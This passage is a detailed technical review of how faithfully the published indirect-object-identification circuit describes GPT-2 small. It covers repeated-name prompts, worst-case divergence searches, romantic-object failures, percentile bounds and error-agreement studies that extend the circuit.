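In all these passages, S2 is still the last name before the blank. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John, who had driven Mary there, gave a drink to", both names occur twice, but the last one is "Mary". Avoiding the most recent name gives "John", avoiding the subject gives "Mary", and strict elimination gives no answer. Testing the model on a few hundred sentences like this would reveal more about its rule than testing it on another thousand with "Mary was happy" in the middle.

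### The isolated circuit on repeated names

All of these results come from the full model. Nainani and colleagues also ran the published circuit by itself on 200 DoubleIO prompts, which mention the IO twice before the final clause, and 200 TripleIO prompts, which mention it three times. Their DoubleIO example is the sentence with "Mary was happy" in the middle.

| | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|
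| Full model's logit difference | 2.118 | 1.227 |
| Published circuit's logit difference | 2.722 | 3.174 |
| Circuit ÷ model | 1.285 | 2.586 |

The full model prefers the IO by about 8 to 1 on DoubleIO prompts and by about 3.4 to 1 on TripleIO prompts. Nainani and colleagues report that the model's confidence in the right answer on DoubleIO is about 89%, which corresponds to odds of 8 to 1 if the two names are the only options.

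Their DoubleIO figure is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 1.23, because the two sets repeat the names in different ways. In one set the extra mention is part of the opening sentence ("... went to the store, Mary was happy"), and in the other it is in a separate sentence about a good day or a friend. The frames around it may also differ. The model's TripleIO score of 1.227 nearly matches Wang and colleagues' figure only by coincidence. On Rai and colleagues' filler sentences, which repeat the IO in another way, GPT-2 small was wrong nearly a third of the time. The size of the effect evidently depends on how the sentence repeats the IO, so no single number describes how well the model handles repeated names.

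The model and the circuit ran on the same prompts, so the comparison between them is sound. The circuit is unfaithful here because it gives the correct name higher odds than the model does. On TripleIO, the circuit's odds are about 24 to 1, seven times the model's.

Across the two sets, the model's logit difference drops and the circuit's rises as mentions of the IO increase. The circuit's scores are close to its average on ordinary template sentences (3.10 in Wang and colleagues' test). The extra mentions seem to have little effect on the isolated circuit, and most of the excess in the ratio comes from the fall in the model's score.

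### S2 Hacking

Nainani and colleagues traced this to a side effect of the ablation, which they named S2 Hacking. In the DoubleIO example it works as follows:

1. In the full model, the Duplicate Token and Induction heads run at every token. They can detect a repeated name at the second "Mary" and another at the second "John".
2. The published circuit has these heads only at S2. To run it alone, the researchers keep the path from S2 into the duplicate-detecting heads and ablate the competing path from IO2.
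3. Only the second "John" now carries a mark for repetition. At END, S-Inhibition head 8.6 attends to S2 alone, with no attention going to the second "Mary".
4. The S-Inhibition heads therefore send the Name Movers a clear signal to avoid "John" and no signal to avoid "Mary".
5. The Name Movers copy "Mary", and the circuit prefers her by a wider margin than the full model does.

The hard part of a DoubleIO prompt is choosing which of the two repeated names to rule out. The isolated circuit does not have to make this choice, because the researcher has in effect already made it. To place the heads, someone must label one of the repeated names S2, and the ablation then removes everything that marks the other name as repeated.

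The same procedure is harmless on the templates. The IO occurs only once there, so a duplicate-detecting head detects nothing at the IO's position, and ablating that head loses no information about a repeat. The problem appears only when a second name is repeated. Miller and colleagues had already concluded that faithfulness scores reflect the researcher's methods as well as the circuit, and this is an unusually clear example.

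A rough calculation shows how little attention the second "Mary" would need to attract. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the position and token signals, complete and correct signals were worth about 3.30 in the fitted formula, and complete but inverted ones about −3.30. The second "Mary" supplies inverted signals, since it points to the IO as the name to avoid. Let w be the share of the S-Inhibition heads' attention that goes to S2, counting only what they give to the two repeated names. If the signals mix in proportion to attention, then

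logit difference ≈ 3.30 × (2w − 1)

When all the attention is on S2, w is 1 and the result is 3.30, close to that of an ordinary template sentence. When the attention is split evenly, the result is zero, the tie expected from strict elimination. The model's DoubleIO score of 2.118 corresponds to w = 0.82, and the score of 1.23 from the passages about a good day corresponds to w = 0.69. The heads would therefore need to give the second "Mary" only about a fifth to a third of this attention to weaken the preference this much.

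These shares are estimated rather than measured, and the formula comes from sentences in which only one name was repeated. The second "Mary" also gives the Name Movers another place to copy the right answer from, which would partly make up for the inhibition, so the real split could be more even. Measuring the attention of the four heads on the same prompts would be an easy way to check the estimates.

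### Repairing the circuit

If the missing path is the problem, restoring it should bring the circuit closer to the model. Nainani and colleagues kept all 26 heads in the circuit and gave them additional inputs, adding 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. DoubleIO has one extra mention and TripleIO has two, so the doubling suggests that each mention needs the same set of inputs.

The repair lowered the ratio to about 0.77 on DoubleIO and 0.78 on TripleIO. The circuit now prefers the correct name less strongly than the full model does, as on the templates, where the ratio was 0.87.

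The repair is a large improvement for TripleIO, where the ratio went from 1.586 above a perfect score to about 0.22 below it. It is hardly an improvement for DoubleIO, where the published circuit was 0.285 too high and the repaired one is 0.235 too low. The DoubleIO error in logit difference shrank from about 0.60 to 0.50. With 200 prompts that vary about as much as template sentences do, the standard error of a mean is around 0.1. A paired comparison would be more precise, but an improvement of 0.1 is still too small to be strong evidence.

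Judging the repair only by its distance from 1 would be a little unfair, however, because the original DoubleIO score came close to 1 partly through two errors that cancelled. The circuit lacks some parts that help the model choose the IO, which lowers its score, and the ablation removes the competing signal, which raises it. Restoring the competing signal exposes the first error. The repaired circuit can therefore reasonably be interpreted as a better account of how the model does the task, even though its score barely improves. The DoubleIO ratio alone doesn't establish this, and most of the support comes from TripleIO and from the change in where head 8.6 attends.

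The circuit detects a repeated name by two routes, and the longer one is harder to restore for "Mary". The Duplicate Token heads need only attend from the second "Mary" to the first. The longer route uses the Induction heads, which also depend on Previous Token heads 2.2 and 4.11. The published circuit includes those two heads only at the token after the first "John", and they would also have to act at the token after the first "Mary".

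That token is "and" in ABBA order and a verb in BABA order. For the token after the first "John", it is the other way around. The position signal depends heavily on "and", so it affects the two repeated names differently, and swapping the first two names reverses any advantage one has over the other. Franco and colleagues found that circuits for single prompts fall into separate groups by name order even when only the subject is repeated. Repeating the IO could make the difference larger. Separate scores for ABBA and BABA prompts would therefore be more informative than one average, both for the full model and for the repaired circuit.

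### Same heads or same mechanism

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well", because it reuses all of its heads and needs only some extra inputs. On these prompts, that is right if "the circuit" means a list of heads, but not if it means the set of heads at fixed positions that Wang and colleagues tested. Without the repair, that set's logit difference on TripleIO is more than two and a half times the model's. The three-step algorithm also fails as stated, since GPT-2 small still answers when the algorithm gives no answer.

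An overlap of 26 heads out of 26 may also mean less than it seems to, because a search that starts from the published circuit and adds connections until the score looks right will keep every original head, whether or not the model needs it for the new prompts. Such a search could also return the old heads with new connections when the model actually uses some heads outside that circuit.

Nainani and colleagues answer this objection well by also running path patching on the new prompts. Path patching doesn't start from a list of approved heads, and it found the same heads. This independent evidence for the overlap makes it unlikely that GPT-2 small switches to an entirely different set of heads when both names are repeated.

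This result is weaker evidence that no other components take part. The repaired circuits recover less than four-fifths of the model's logit difference, and heads outside the 26 may supply some of the rest. Path patching of single heads also tends to miss backup heads. Showing that all 26 heads are still needed would require repeating the minimality test on DoubleIO and TripleIO prompts, removing each head from the repaired circuit together with suitable sets of other heads.

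*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compared IOI with a task called Colored Objects, in which the model has to name the colour of one object from a list. In GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, the two tasks shared about 78% of their most important heads. If tasks this different have so many heads in common, we should expect a very high overlap between two kinds of IOI sentence.

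The same work shows that a head can be available without doing its usual job. Parts of the IOI circuit were inactive on Colored Objects, and intervening to make them act more as they do in IOI raised accuracy from 49.6% to 93.7%. The result depended on whether the inhibition reached the heads that copy the answer, which a list of heads would not have shown.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and the question-answering benchmark ARC, while circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task. The paper concludes that shared components need not reflect a shared algorithm, since some may be necessary for every task.

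Nainani and colleagues have more evidence than overlap, so their case is stronger than most claims of this kind. They identify which path is missing, how its absence affects head 8.6, and why the circuit's preference then becomes too strong. These details support the idea that the model applies the same duplicate detection and inhibition to both names. But they don't explain why the S-Inhibition heads usually attend more to the second "John", and without that explanation the mechanism is still not enough to predict which name the model will choose.

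The failure is partly due to how Wang and colleagues specified the circuit. On the templates, "at S2" and "at every repeated name" refer to the same token, so their experiments could not distinguish the two definitions. Under the broader definition, the duplicate-detecting heads would already act at the second "Mary", and much of the repair would be unnecessary. The circuit would also have to select between the two repeated names without a researcher labelling one as the subject.

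## Searching template sentences for disagreement

The circuit is at fault when its output differs from the model's, which can happen even on sentences the model gets right. An extra mention of Mary makes GPT-2 small choose "John" more often, but the circuit is not at fault if it does the same when isolated. Wang and colleagues wrote their passages to fool the model, and left the circuit's behaviour on them to future work. By contrast, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for disagreement between the circuit and the model on ordinary template sentences, where the published circuit should perform best.

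They look at the worst cases because a good average can hide a missing component. If an extra component is necessary for only a few sentences in a thousand, leaving it out of the circuit barely changes the average. Anyone using the circuit to guarantee something about the model would still need to know about those sentences.

### A million pairs of sentences

Each test uses two sentences: the one being completed, and a replacement sentence with other names that supplies the values for resample ablation. The researchers drew 1,000 of each and combined every test sentence with every replacement, which gives a million pairs. For each pair, the procedure is:

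1. Run the full model on both sentences and save what every component writes.
2. Run the model on the test sentence again. For each connection outside the circuit, subtract what it carried for the test sentence and add what it carried for the replacement sentence.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the model's normal output and the output of this altered run, over the whole vocabulary.

They then looked at the largest divergences. Their test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' because they ablated connections instead of whole heads.

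The procedure draws a large random sample of sentences and examines those with the highest divergence. A search that changed one word at a time to increase the divergence might well find worse cases. The sample is also fairly small relative to the number of possible sentences, since eight objects and about 100 names allow some 79,000 even before the place varies.

The wording seems not to have varied within an experiment. In the paper's list of the ten worst pairs, two people always "went to the" house, school or some other place, and in the list from a second experiment, they always "had a lot of fun at the" place. The paper mentions that this wording would be easy to change. Every listed test sentence is also in ABBA order, on which Miller and colleagues found the published circuit less faithful. So the search covers names, places and objects, with less variety than the original 15 templates.

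### Any replacement or a matched one

The two experiments differ in which replacement sentences they allow. In the unrestricted setting, any replacement can go with any test sentence. In the matched setting, as in the original dataset, the replacement has the same place and object as the test sentence and differs only in its names. The researchers drew a million pairs independently for this setting instead of crossing two lists.

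| KL divergence | Unrestricted | Matched |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 0.59 |
| Median | 5.12 | 0.42 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 1.65 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 2.49 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 3.85 |
| Maximum | 14.64 | 8.83 |

If the model is certain of one word, the KL divergence is −ln(q), where q is the probability that the circuit gives that word. In that case, a divergence of 0.59 means that the circuit gives the word a probability of 55%, 2.49 means 8%, 5.15 means about 0.6%, and 8.83 means about 1 in 7,000.

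In the matched setting, the circuit stays fairly close to the model on most pairs but is very far from it on a few. The maximum is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In the unrestricted setting, the whole distribution is higher, and even its 25th percentile, 4.01, exceeds the matched setting's 99.9th percentile. Its maximum is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, not far beyond the five or so expected from a million draws from a normal distribution. The unrestricted mean is therefore a poor guide to unusual sentences, because the circuit does badly on nearly every sentence when the replacement is about something else.

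This happens because the ablated connections carry everything their components have picked up from the replacement sentence, not just its names. A sentence about a basketball at a house might receive traces of a drink in a garden. Two random sentences have the same object only one time in eight, so almost every unrestricted pair has a mismatch, and the average shifts as well as the tail. Some of the gap between the two settings could also come from the change of frame, since the researchers don't report both settings on the same frame.

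They give three reasons for allowing any replacement. First, Wang and colleagues' explanation involves finding names, detecting duplicates and inhibiting attention, none of which depends on the place or object. Second, the task does not require the ablated information. Third, the replacement still follows the same template.

These are good reasons to expect the circuit to choose the right name whatever the replacement is about, but weaker reasons to expect it to match the model's entire output. Ablation is supposed to remove information, but here it also adds wrong information from another sentence. If the replaced components make "them" more likely because two people in that other sentence are thirsty, the KL divergence rises, even though the circuit was never meant to determine the probability of "them".

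In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this objection. They call it context distortion when replaced signals change the conditions under which the rest of the circuit operates. They selected 100 cases from 14 tasks, including IOI, in which a faithfulness score ranked the worse of two equal-sized circuits higher. The worse circuit was the one that matched the model's answers less often. Restoring the model's own signals on some of the excluded connections reversed the ranking in 96 cases, including 49 of the 50 that had used replacements from real prompts. A signal that is natural in one sentence can therefore still disrupt the computation in another. The experiment tested rankings of circuits, not the divergence on a single sentence, and the restored signals may perform some of the computation that the circuit should perform itself.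 Still, the result makes it hard to accept the unrestricted numbers as a measure of what the circuit lacks.

A circuit in GPT-2 small for completing a range of years, as in "from the year 1694 to 16", did better in the same search. Its maximum divergence with matched replacements was only 0.60, and its most likely answer was valid in each of the ten worst cases.

### One failure from each setting

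The worst unrestricted pair tests the sentence "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". In its replacement, Samuel and Adam go to the garden and Daniel gives someone a drink. In the worst pair from the matched list, Stephen and Jacob have a lot of fun at the house before Jacob gives someone a necklace. In its replacement, Jacob and Kelly are at the house and Adam gives the necklace. The table shows the three highest-scoring words for each, with their logits.

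| Test sentence | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Tiffany and Sean | Tiffany (19.60), the (14.24), Sean (13.91) | them (17.16), the (16.74), Daniel (15.45) |
| Stephen and Jacob | Stephen (17.77), the (14.43), his (14.32) | Jacob (20.96), the (14.43), his (14.27) |

For Tiffany and Sean, the model gives "Tiffany" about 200 times the probability of "the". The circuit's top prediction is "them", which would sensibly complete the replacement sentence, where Samuel and Adam could both get a drink. Its third-ranked prediction is "Daniel", who isn't in the test sentence. So the output looks more like a continuation of the replacement sentence than a wrong answer about who received the basketball. The published scores don't show whether the circuit ranks Tiffany or Sean higher.

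The divergences in this list also conflict with the listed words. A divergence of 14.64 means that the circuit gives "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million. But two of the other nine pairs have divergences above 13 even though the circuit's top word is the correct name. In one of them, "Erica" has a logit of 17.19 and the second-ranked word has 15.93, which should give a divergence nearer 1. The researchers got the listed words by rerunning the model and circuit on the ten pairs, and something may have differed between the runs. The unrestricted divergences are best treated as uncertain until someone explains the discrepancy.

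The scores in the matched list are compatible with their divergences. However, the worst pair in that list, the one about Stephen and Jacob, has a divergence of 7.07, while the reported maximum is 8.83, so the list and the summary statistics probably come from different samples.

The failure on Stephen and Jacob is much more interesting because the circuit predicts the wrong name, and predicting the right one is its main function. The circuit gives "the" exactly the same logit as the model does, and "his" almost the same. But the model makes "Stephen" about 28 times as likely as "the", while the circuit makes "Jacob" nearly 700 times as likely as "the". "Jacob" is the repeated name, which the S-Inhibition heads should steer attention away from. In all ten pairs in the matched list, the model's top word is the indirect object and the circuit's is the subject.

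In these ten cases the model behaves as the three-step algorithm predicts, so they don't count against the algorithm. They do show that the circuit isn't sufficient, because the 26 heads with these replacement values don't produce the model's answer. The search is poorly suited to finding the opposite failure, in which the model picks the subject and the circuit doesn't. KL divergence is largest where the model is confident and the circuit disagrees, so sentences on which the model is less confident rarely reach the top of the list. Zhang and colleagues measure this opposite failure with error agreement.

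### Replacements that contain the wrong answer

The replacement sentence for Stephen and Jacob is itself flawed, because it includes "Jacob" as one of the two possible recipients, in the position where the test sentence has "Stephen". The ablated components may therefore carry a signal that Jacob should receive the necklace. The ablation was meant to remove information about the answer, but here it could be supplying the wrong answer.

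The same thing happens in three of the ten matched pairs, each time with the subject's name in the first slot. If the program draws names at random from about 100, this should happen in roughly one pair in a hundred, so these replacements probably help cause some of the worst failures. They can't explain all of them, because the circuit also puts the subject first in the other seven pairs. In one of those, the replacement contains the correct name, as the giver, and in the other six it shares no name with the test sentence. A better search would exclude replacements that share a name with the test sentence and report how far the tail shrinks.

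Rachel is the subject in four of the ten matched pairs, and in each of them "Rachel" is the model's second-ranked prediction. GPT-2 small gives some names higher logits regardless of the sentence. If the circuit lacks whatever normally counteracts this for "Rachel", it would do badly on sentences where she is the subject. This is only a guess from four sentences, but the same name would be very unlikely to appear as the subject in four of ten pairs by chance.

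### Romantic objects

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst pairs often involve a kiss or a necklace. They suggest that some parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active when a romantic object appears. If so, the circuit is missing a mechanism that would hardly show up in average scores.

The eight objects in the dataset are a ring, a kiss, a bone, a basketball, a computer, a necklace, a drink and a snack, each equally likely. The table below gives their counts in the two lists. The unrestricted list has two columns because its ten pairs contain only six different test sentences, and the one in which Justin gives a kiss to Erica or someone else appears four times.

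| Object | Unrestricted, pairs | Unrestricted, different sentences | Matched, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Necklace | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Basketball | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bone, computer, drink or snack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six of the ten unrestricted pairs include a kiss or necklace, where chance would give two or three. But some sentences appear in more than one pair. Only six are distinct, and three of those include a kiss or necklace, which would happen by chance about one time in six. The other three, including the worst one, are about basketballs. Five of the ten pairs also use the same replacement, the one about Samuel, Adam and Daniel.

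The matched list is better evidence because its ten test sentences are all different. Seven of them involve a kiss or a necklace. Assuming the sentences are independent, chance would produce seven or more only about once in 300 tries. The researchers had already seen the pattern in earlier versions of the experiment, so it isn't purely a post hoc finding. But across both lists, basketballs, kisses and necklaces each appear in five different sentences, so any explanation based on romance also has to account for the basketballs.

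The names may explain the unrestricted list better than the objects do. In all six of its test sentences, a man gives something to a woman, and all the replacement sentences have only men's names. If the ablated components carry information about people's gender, swapping in values from a sentence about three men would do the most damage when the right answer is a woman's name. The matched list has no such pattern, and a woman is the giver in five of its ten sentences.

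To go beyond the top ten, the researchers grouped all the unrestricted pairs by object and place, and drew heatmaps of the maximum and the highest percentiles in each group. They report that kisses, necklaces, some other objects and some combinations of object and place do especially poorly. The million pairs come from only 1,000 test sentences, each used in 1,000 pairs, and each object occurs in only about 125 of those sentences. The worst 0.1% of the pairs for "kiss" is about 125 pairs, so the single sentence about Erica and Justin could determine that percentile.

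The matched setting also narrows what the dormant components could be. In this setting, the replacement sentence is about a kiss whenever the test sentence is, so components that respond to kisses should be active in both. Replacing their values can do harm only if those values also depend on the names. The missing components would therefore have to do more than detect romance. They would have to be something like additional name-movers that switch on for romantic objects. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso leave the search for such components to future work.

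An easy, direct test would be to take each test sentence and its replacement, keep all the names and the place, and change only the object in both sentences, trying all eight. If romantic objects matter, the divergence should be higher for "kiss" and "necklace" than for the other objects in most of these sets of eight. The hypothesis is currently plausible for the matched setting, but the unrestricted setting gives it little support.

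### How rare the failures are

No random sample can establish the worst case, since a pair that occurs once in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a million independent draws. A sample can put a limit on a high percentile, however, and the researchers proved how large it has to be. Suppose we want a value that is at least as high as the true p-th percentile (with p as a fraction). We draw n independent pairs, sort their divergences from lowest to highest, and take the one at rank

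k = (p + ε) × n, rounded up

where ε is a small safety margin. This value falls below the true percentile only if at least k of the n draws do. Each draw has probability p of doing so, which means that the chance of success is a binomial probability:

P(value ≥ true percentile) = P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1)

For the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01, 1,282 samples are enough for 95% confidence. The value to use is the one at rank 1,231, with 51 values above it. On average, about 1,218 of the 1,282 draws fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8. The probability that 1,231 or more fall below it is less than 5%.

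The calculation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which is useful when the tail is in doubt. Higher percentiles need larger samples. The 99.9th percentile, with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, requires 31,236 pairs. The draws must also be independent. The million matched pairs are, but the million unrestricted ones aren't, because they come from only 1,000 test sentences and 1,000 replacements. The researchers suggest treating the unrestricted pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider an underestimate. This gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with a margin of 0.01. Any such bound applies only to sentences drawn from the same frame and word lists, with the same rule for choosing replacements.

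A test by Geng and colleagues gives a better idea of how often the circuit and the model choose different names. They converted the published circuit into 963 connections and tested it on 100 ABBA sentences, with three replacement sentences for each. The circuit chose the same name as the model in 99% of the runs, all but three out of 300. When they swapped three quarters of its connections for others, agreement dropped to 48%, about the same as guessing between two names.

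The published circuit also did better than circuits of the same size found by four automatic methods, whose average agreement ranged from 86% to 98%. So the confident errors about Jacob and Rachel are probably extreme cases among a small minority of disagreements, although 300 runs are too few to learn much about that minority. These results are considerably more favourable to the 26 heads than the unrestricted mean.

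### Later work on worst cases

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso hoped that researchers would build the tail of the distribution into the search for circuits, so that a method would prefer circuits without severe failures. Later papers have pursued robustness in other ways, and those that tested IOI did not measure the worst case on individual sentences.

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) give a worst-case guarantee about how a circuit depends on the sentences used to find it. Their method repeatedly deletes most of the sentences at random, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and keeps only the connections that nearly every search selects. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they ran 1,000 searches, each on about five sentences drawn from a set of 100. With 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing up to nine sentences in that set would not change the decision about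 any certified connection.

The certified circuit got every template sentence right with 13% of the model's connections, while an ordinary search needed 30% for the same accuracy. However, the guarantee doesn't limit how far the circuit can depart from the model on a given sentence. On a harder set of sentences with distracting clauses, the model was right 79% of the time and the certified circuit 91%, so they must have disagreed on at least 12% of the sentences. Anani and colleagues count this as an improvement because they measure accuracy, but it is a failure of faithfulness for a circuit that is supposed to describe the model. The published circuit is also more accurate than the model when a sentence repeats both names.

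*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee by using neural network verification to find circuits that provably stay faithful over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. According to Anani and colleagues, the verification step limits this approach to small models and simple image datasets, which would rule out GPT-2 small for now.

Another option is to make the model more robust. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in an adversarially trained language model and a standard one. The standard model needed a much larger circuit to get close to complete faithfulness. The faithfulness scores are averages over 200 prompts and come from a retrained model, so they have little bearing on the circuit in the original GPT-2 small.

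The KL divergence, which uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso propose using to guide a search, can favour a circuit that agrees less often with the model. Geng and colleagues made variants of the published circuit by swapping some of its connections for others, then compared pairs of variants. The average divergence favoured the variant with less agreement in 6.1% of pairs with replacements from other prompts, and in 24.7% with mean ablation. A search guided by the largest divergences might be more exposed to this problem, because it would concentrate on the cases in which an unlucky replacement does the most damage.

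## Sentences that GPT-2 small itself gets wrong

In the worst matched pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the model chose the right name and the circuit chose the wrong one. On rare template sentences, GPT-2 small itself is wrong and gives the subject (S) a higher logit than the indirect object (IO). These sentences are a strict test of a circuit because a rule that always outputs the IO explains none of them. If the model uses the 26 heads to choose between the two names, they should also choose the wrong name on these sentences.

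Zhang and colleagues measured correct agreement and error agreement, the shares of the model's right and wrong answers that the circuit also gives. They counted whichever of the two names had the higher logit as the answer. Since there are only two candidates, if the model is wrong and the circuit disagrees with it, the circuit must be giving the right name.

### How many errors the circuits reproduce

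Wang and colleagues found that repeating both names makes errors much more common, but Zhang and colleagues used ordinary template sentences, generating 100,000 test prompts from the 15 templates in both name orders. GPT-2 small gave the subject a higher probability than the indirect object in 884 of them. Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on all 884 errors and on 10,000 of the prompts that the model got right, then weighted the results to represent the full set.

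The published circuit reproduces only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's errors, or about 134, and gives the right name on the other 750. It can still have a normalised score of 0.956 with mean ablation because errors make up less than 1% of the prompts, so they hardly affect the average logit difference.

Circuits found by three automatic methods also reproduced the model's right answers far more often than its errors. ACDC deletes each connection in turn if doing so raises the KL divergence from the model by less than a threshold, EAP-IG ranks connections by gradient estimates, and Edge Pruning learns a gate for each connection. With mean ablation, the published circuit and the automatic ones reproduced between 97.3% and 99.5% of the model's right answers, but only between 11.4% and 41.7% of its errors. ACDC and EAP-IG compared the circuit with the model's whole output and did not use the right answers,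 so scoring the search on accuracy can't explain why their circuits were too accurate.

With resample ablation, the published circuit's error agreement rises to 40.6%, but its correct agreement falls to 91.2%. Over the 100,000 prompts, the circuit reproduces about 360 of the model's 884 errors but gets about 8,700 prompts wrong that the model gets right. It picks the subject roughly ten times as often as the model does, so it was bound to match more of the model's errors.

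### Rare errors and close calls

One could object that the errors occur where the model's logits for the two names are nearly equal. If the logit for "John" is only 0.1 higher than the logit for "Mary", a small inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the answer, and it would be unfair to expect any approximation to get such prompts right.

Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing errors with correct answers that had nearly the same margin, meaning the absolute difference between the model's scores for the two names. They found a match to within 0.1 for 805 of the 884 errors.

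| Circuit | Ablation | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | mean | 94.9% | 14.8% |
| Published | resample | 71.3% | 40.0% |
| Published | trained constants | 98.4% | 10.2% |
| ACDC | mean | 91.1% | 11.3% |
| EAP-IG | mean | 81.9% | 42.4% |
| Edge Pruning | mean | 93.0% | 11.1% |

If random inaccuracy explained the circuit's disagreements with the model, the circuit should reverse right answers about as often as wrong ones at the same margin. With mean ablation, the published circuit reverses 5% of the model's right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. For every other combination of circuit and ablation that Zhang and colleagues tried on IOI, the circuit also agreed with the model more often when the model was right. Trained constants are meant to keep the circuit's output close to the model's, but even with them the circuit agreed with only 10% of the model's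 wrong answers.

Matching by margin answers only part of the objection, because a circuit biased slightly towards the IO on every prompt would produce the same pattern. If it added 0.5 to every logit difference, an error at −0.3 would become a right answer at 0.2, while a right answer at 0.3 would move to 0.8 and stay right. Shifting the circuit's output back towards the subject by a constant controls for this. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts, Zhang and colleagues chose a shift that lowered the published circuit's correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93%. Error agreement rose only from 14.2% to 20.4%. A larger shift would reproduce more errors but fewer right answers.

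So the influence missing from the circuit varies from prompt to prompt, and leaving it out would make the circuit more accurate than the model. The model usually favours the IO by a wide margin, so it errs only when something pushes unusually hard towards the subject. If that push comes from outside the circuit, mean ablation replaces it with an average one, and the answer goes back to the IO. A circuit that contains the main mechanism but lacks the influences that sometimes override it should therefore show low error agreement with the model.

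The rarity of errors could also explain why the automatic methods miss them. Only 135 of the 13,000 prompts that Zhang and colleagues used to find circuits were errors, so connections that matter only for errors have little effect on the search. When they gave errors half of the total weight in an ACDC search, the circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on correct answers. On the 100,000 prompts, this means the circuit lost about 30 correct answers for each error it gained. A search on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results (44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers). These circuits seem to make more errors in general, rather than better predict when the model will err.

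Results on other tasks also suggest that the rarity of errors doesn't fully explain why circuits reproduce them less well than right answers. Zhang and colleagues searched for circuits in Google's Gemma-2 2B on questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. Errors made up 38.4% of the search examples, but the circuits still reproduced right answers better than wrong ones. One automatic circuit was an exception on Docstring, a task about completing the documentation of Python functions. With prompts matched by margin, its error agreement was 69.4% and its correct agreement was 56.7%. A small circuit can therefore have high error agreement, though this one had poor agreement on right answers.

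### Adding heads back

If the errors come from components outside the 26 heads, restoring some of those components should bring the errors back. Zhang and colleagues searched for the ones to restore among 3,574 candidates, each of them a head at a particular kind of position, such as the IO or three tokens before the end. The search worked as follows:

1. Start with the published circuit and a training set of 42,584 prompts, including 463 errors.
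2. Use gradients to estimate which additions would most help the circuit match the model's choices, giving errors and right answers equal weight overall.
3. Run the circuit with the best few candidates added, singly and in groups, and keep the group with the best score. The score rewards error agreement and penalises both large additions and a fall of more than half a point in correct agreement.
4. Repeat, sometimes removing earlier additions that are no longer useful.
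5. On 17,416 other prompts with different pairs of names, choose the smallest extension that keeps at least 90% of the best improvement.

The chosen extension adds 63 nodes to the original 26. On the separate set of 26,000 prompts, which contained 225 errors, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, and correct agreement fell by 0.41 percentage points. The table gives these results as numbers of prompts, along with the results for resample ablation, which the search did not use.

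| Circuit | Ablation | Errors reproduced (of 225) | Right answers contradicted (of 25,775) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | mean | 32 | 170 |
| Extended | mean | 169 | 276 |
| Published | resample | 92 | 2,214 |
| Extended | resample | 137 | 601 |

With mean ablation, the extended circuit reproduces 137 more of the model's errors than the published circuit but 106 fewer of its right answers, so it agrees with the model on only 31 more prompts out of 26,000. A rule that always picks the IO disagrees with the model on 225 prompts, compared with 363 for the published circuit and 332 for the extended one. Overall agreement is a poor measure here because it favours this rule, which explains nothing about the errors.

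The published circuit makes about as many errors as the model, but mostly on different prompts. It picks the subject on about 202 of the 26,000 prompts and the model does so on 225, but only 32 of these prompts are the same. Chance would produce an overlap of about two, so the 26 heads do carry some information about which prompts are difficult. They are still a poor guide, since the model agrees only about 16% of the time when the published circuit picks the subject, compared with 38% for the extended circuit.

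A search through thousands of candidates can find one that looks good by luck, and adding any 63 nodes makes a circuit more like the full model. Zhang and colleagues therefore built random extensions with a matching structure. The random extensions' error agreement ranged from 17.3% to 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. About a quarter of the improvement could come from restoring that many components of any kind, but the rest depends on which components are restored.

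The results with resample ablation are in some ways more convincing. Adding the 63 nodes made the circuit reproduce 45 more of GPT-2 small's errors, and also corrected it on about 1,600 sentences that the model gets right. If the extension simply made the circuit favour the subject, it would have reproduced more errors but got fewer answers right.

It is less certain how many right answers the repair loses. On a fresh set of 5,200 prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than twice the earlier fall and above the half-point limit that Zhang and colleagues had set. A fall of that size on the 26,000 prompts would lose about 219 right answers, more than the 137 errors that the repair gained. The repair is good evidence that parts of the model outside the circuit cause many of the errors, but the 89-node circuit is not yet clearly a better overall description of the model.

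### How a bone changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues then looked at the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, to find out what the added heads were doing. In one example, "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the right answer is "Sara". They traced two computations that the published circuit lacks, one involving the object and the other the indirect object's name.

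The object matters because some of the added heads read it, and their output changes how the S-Inhibition heads read the information at the second "Courtney" (S2). This alters the Name Movers' queries, so they attend more to "Courtney" and copy the wrong name.

To test this account, the researchers took the part of the S-Inhibition heads' output that comes from S2 and measured how it differed between the two circuits. They inserted that difference into the queries of the published circuit's Name Movers, without changing the keys or values. This alone made the published circuit give the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

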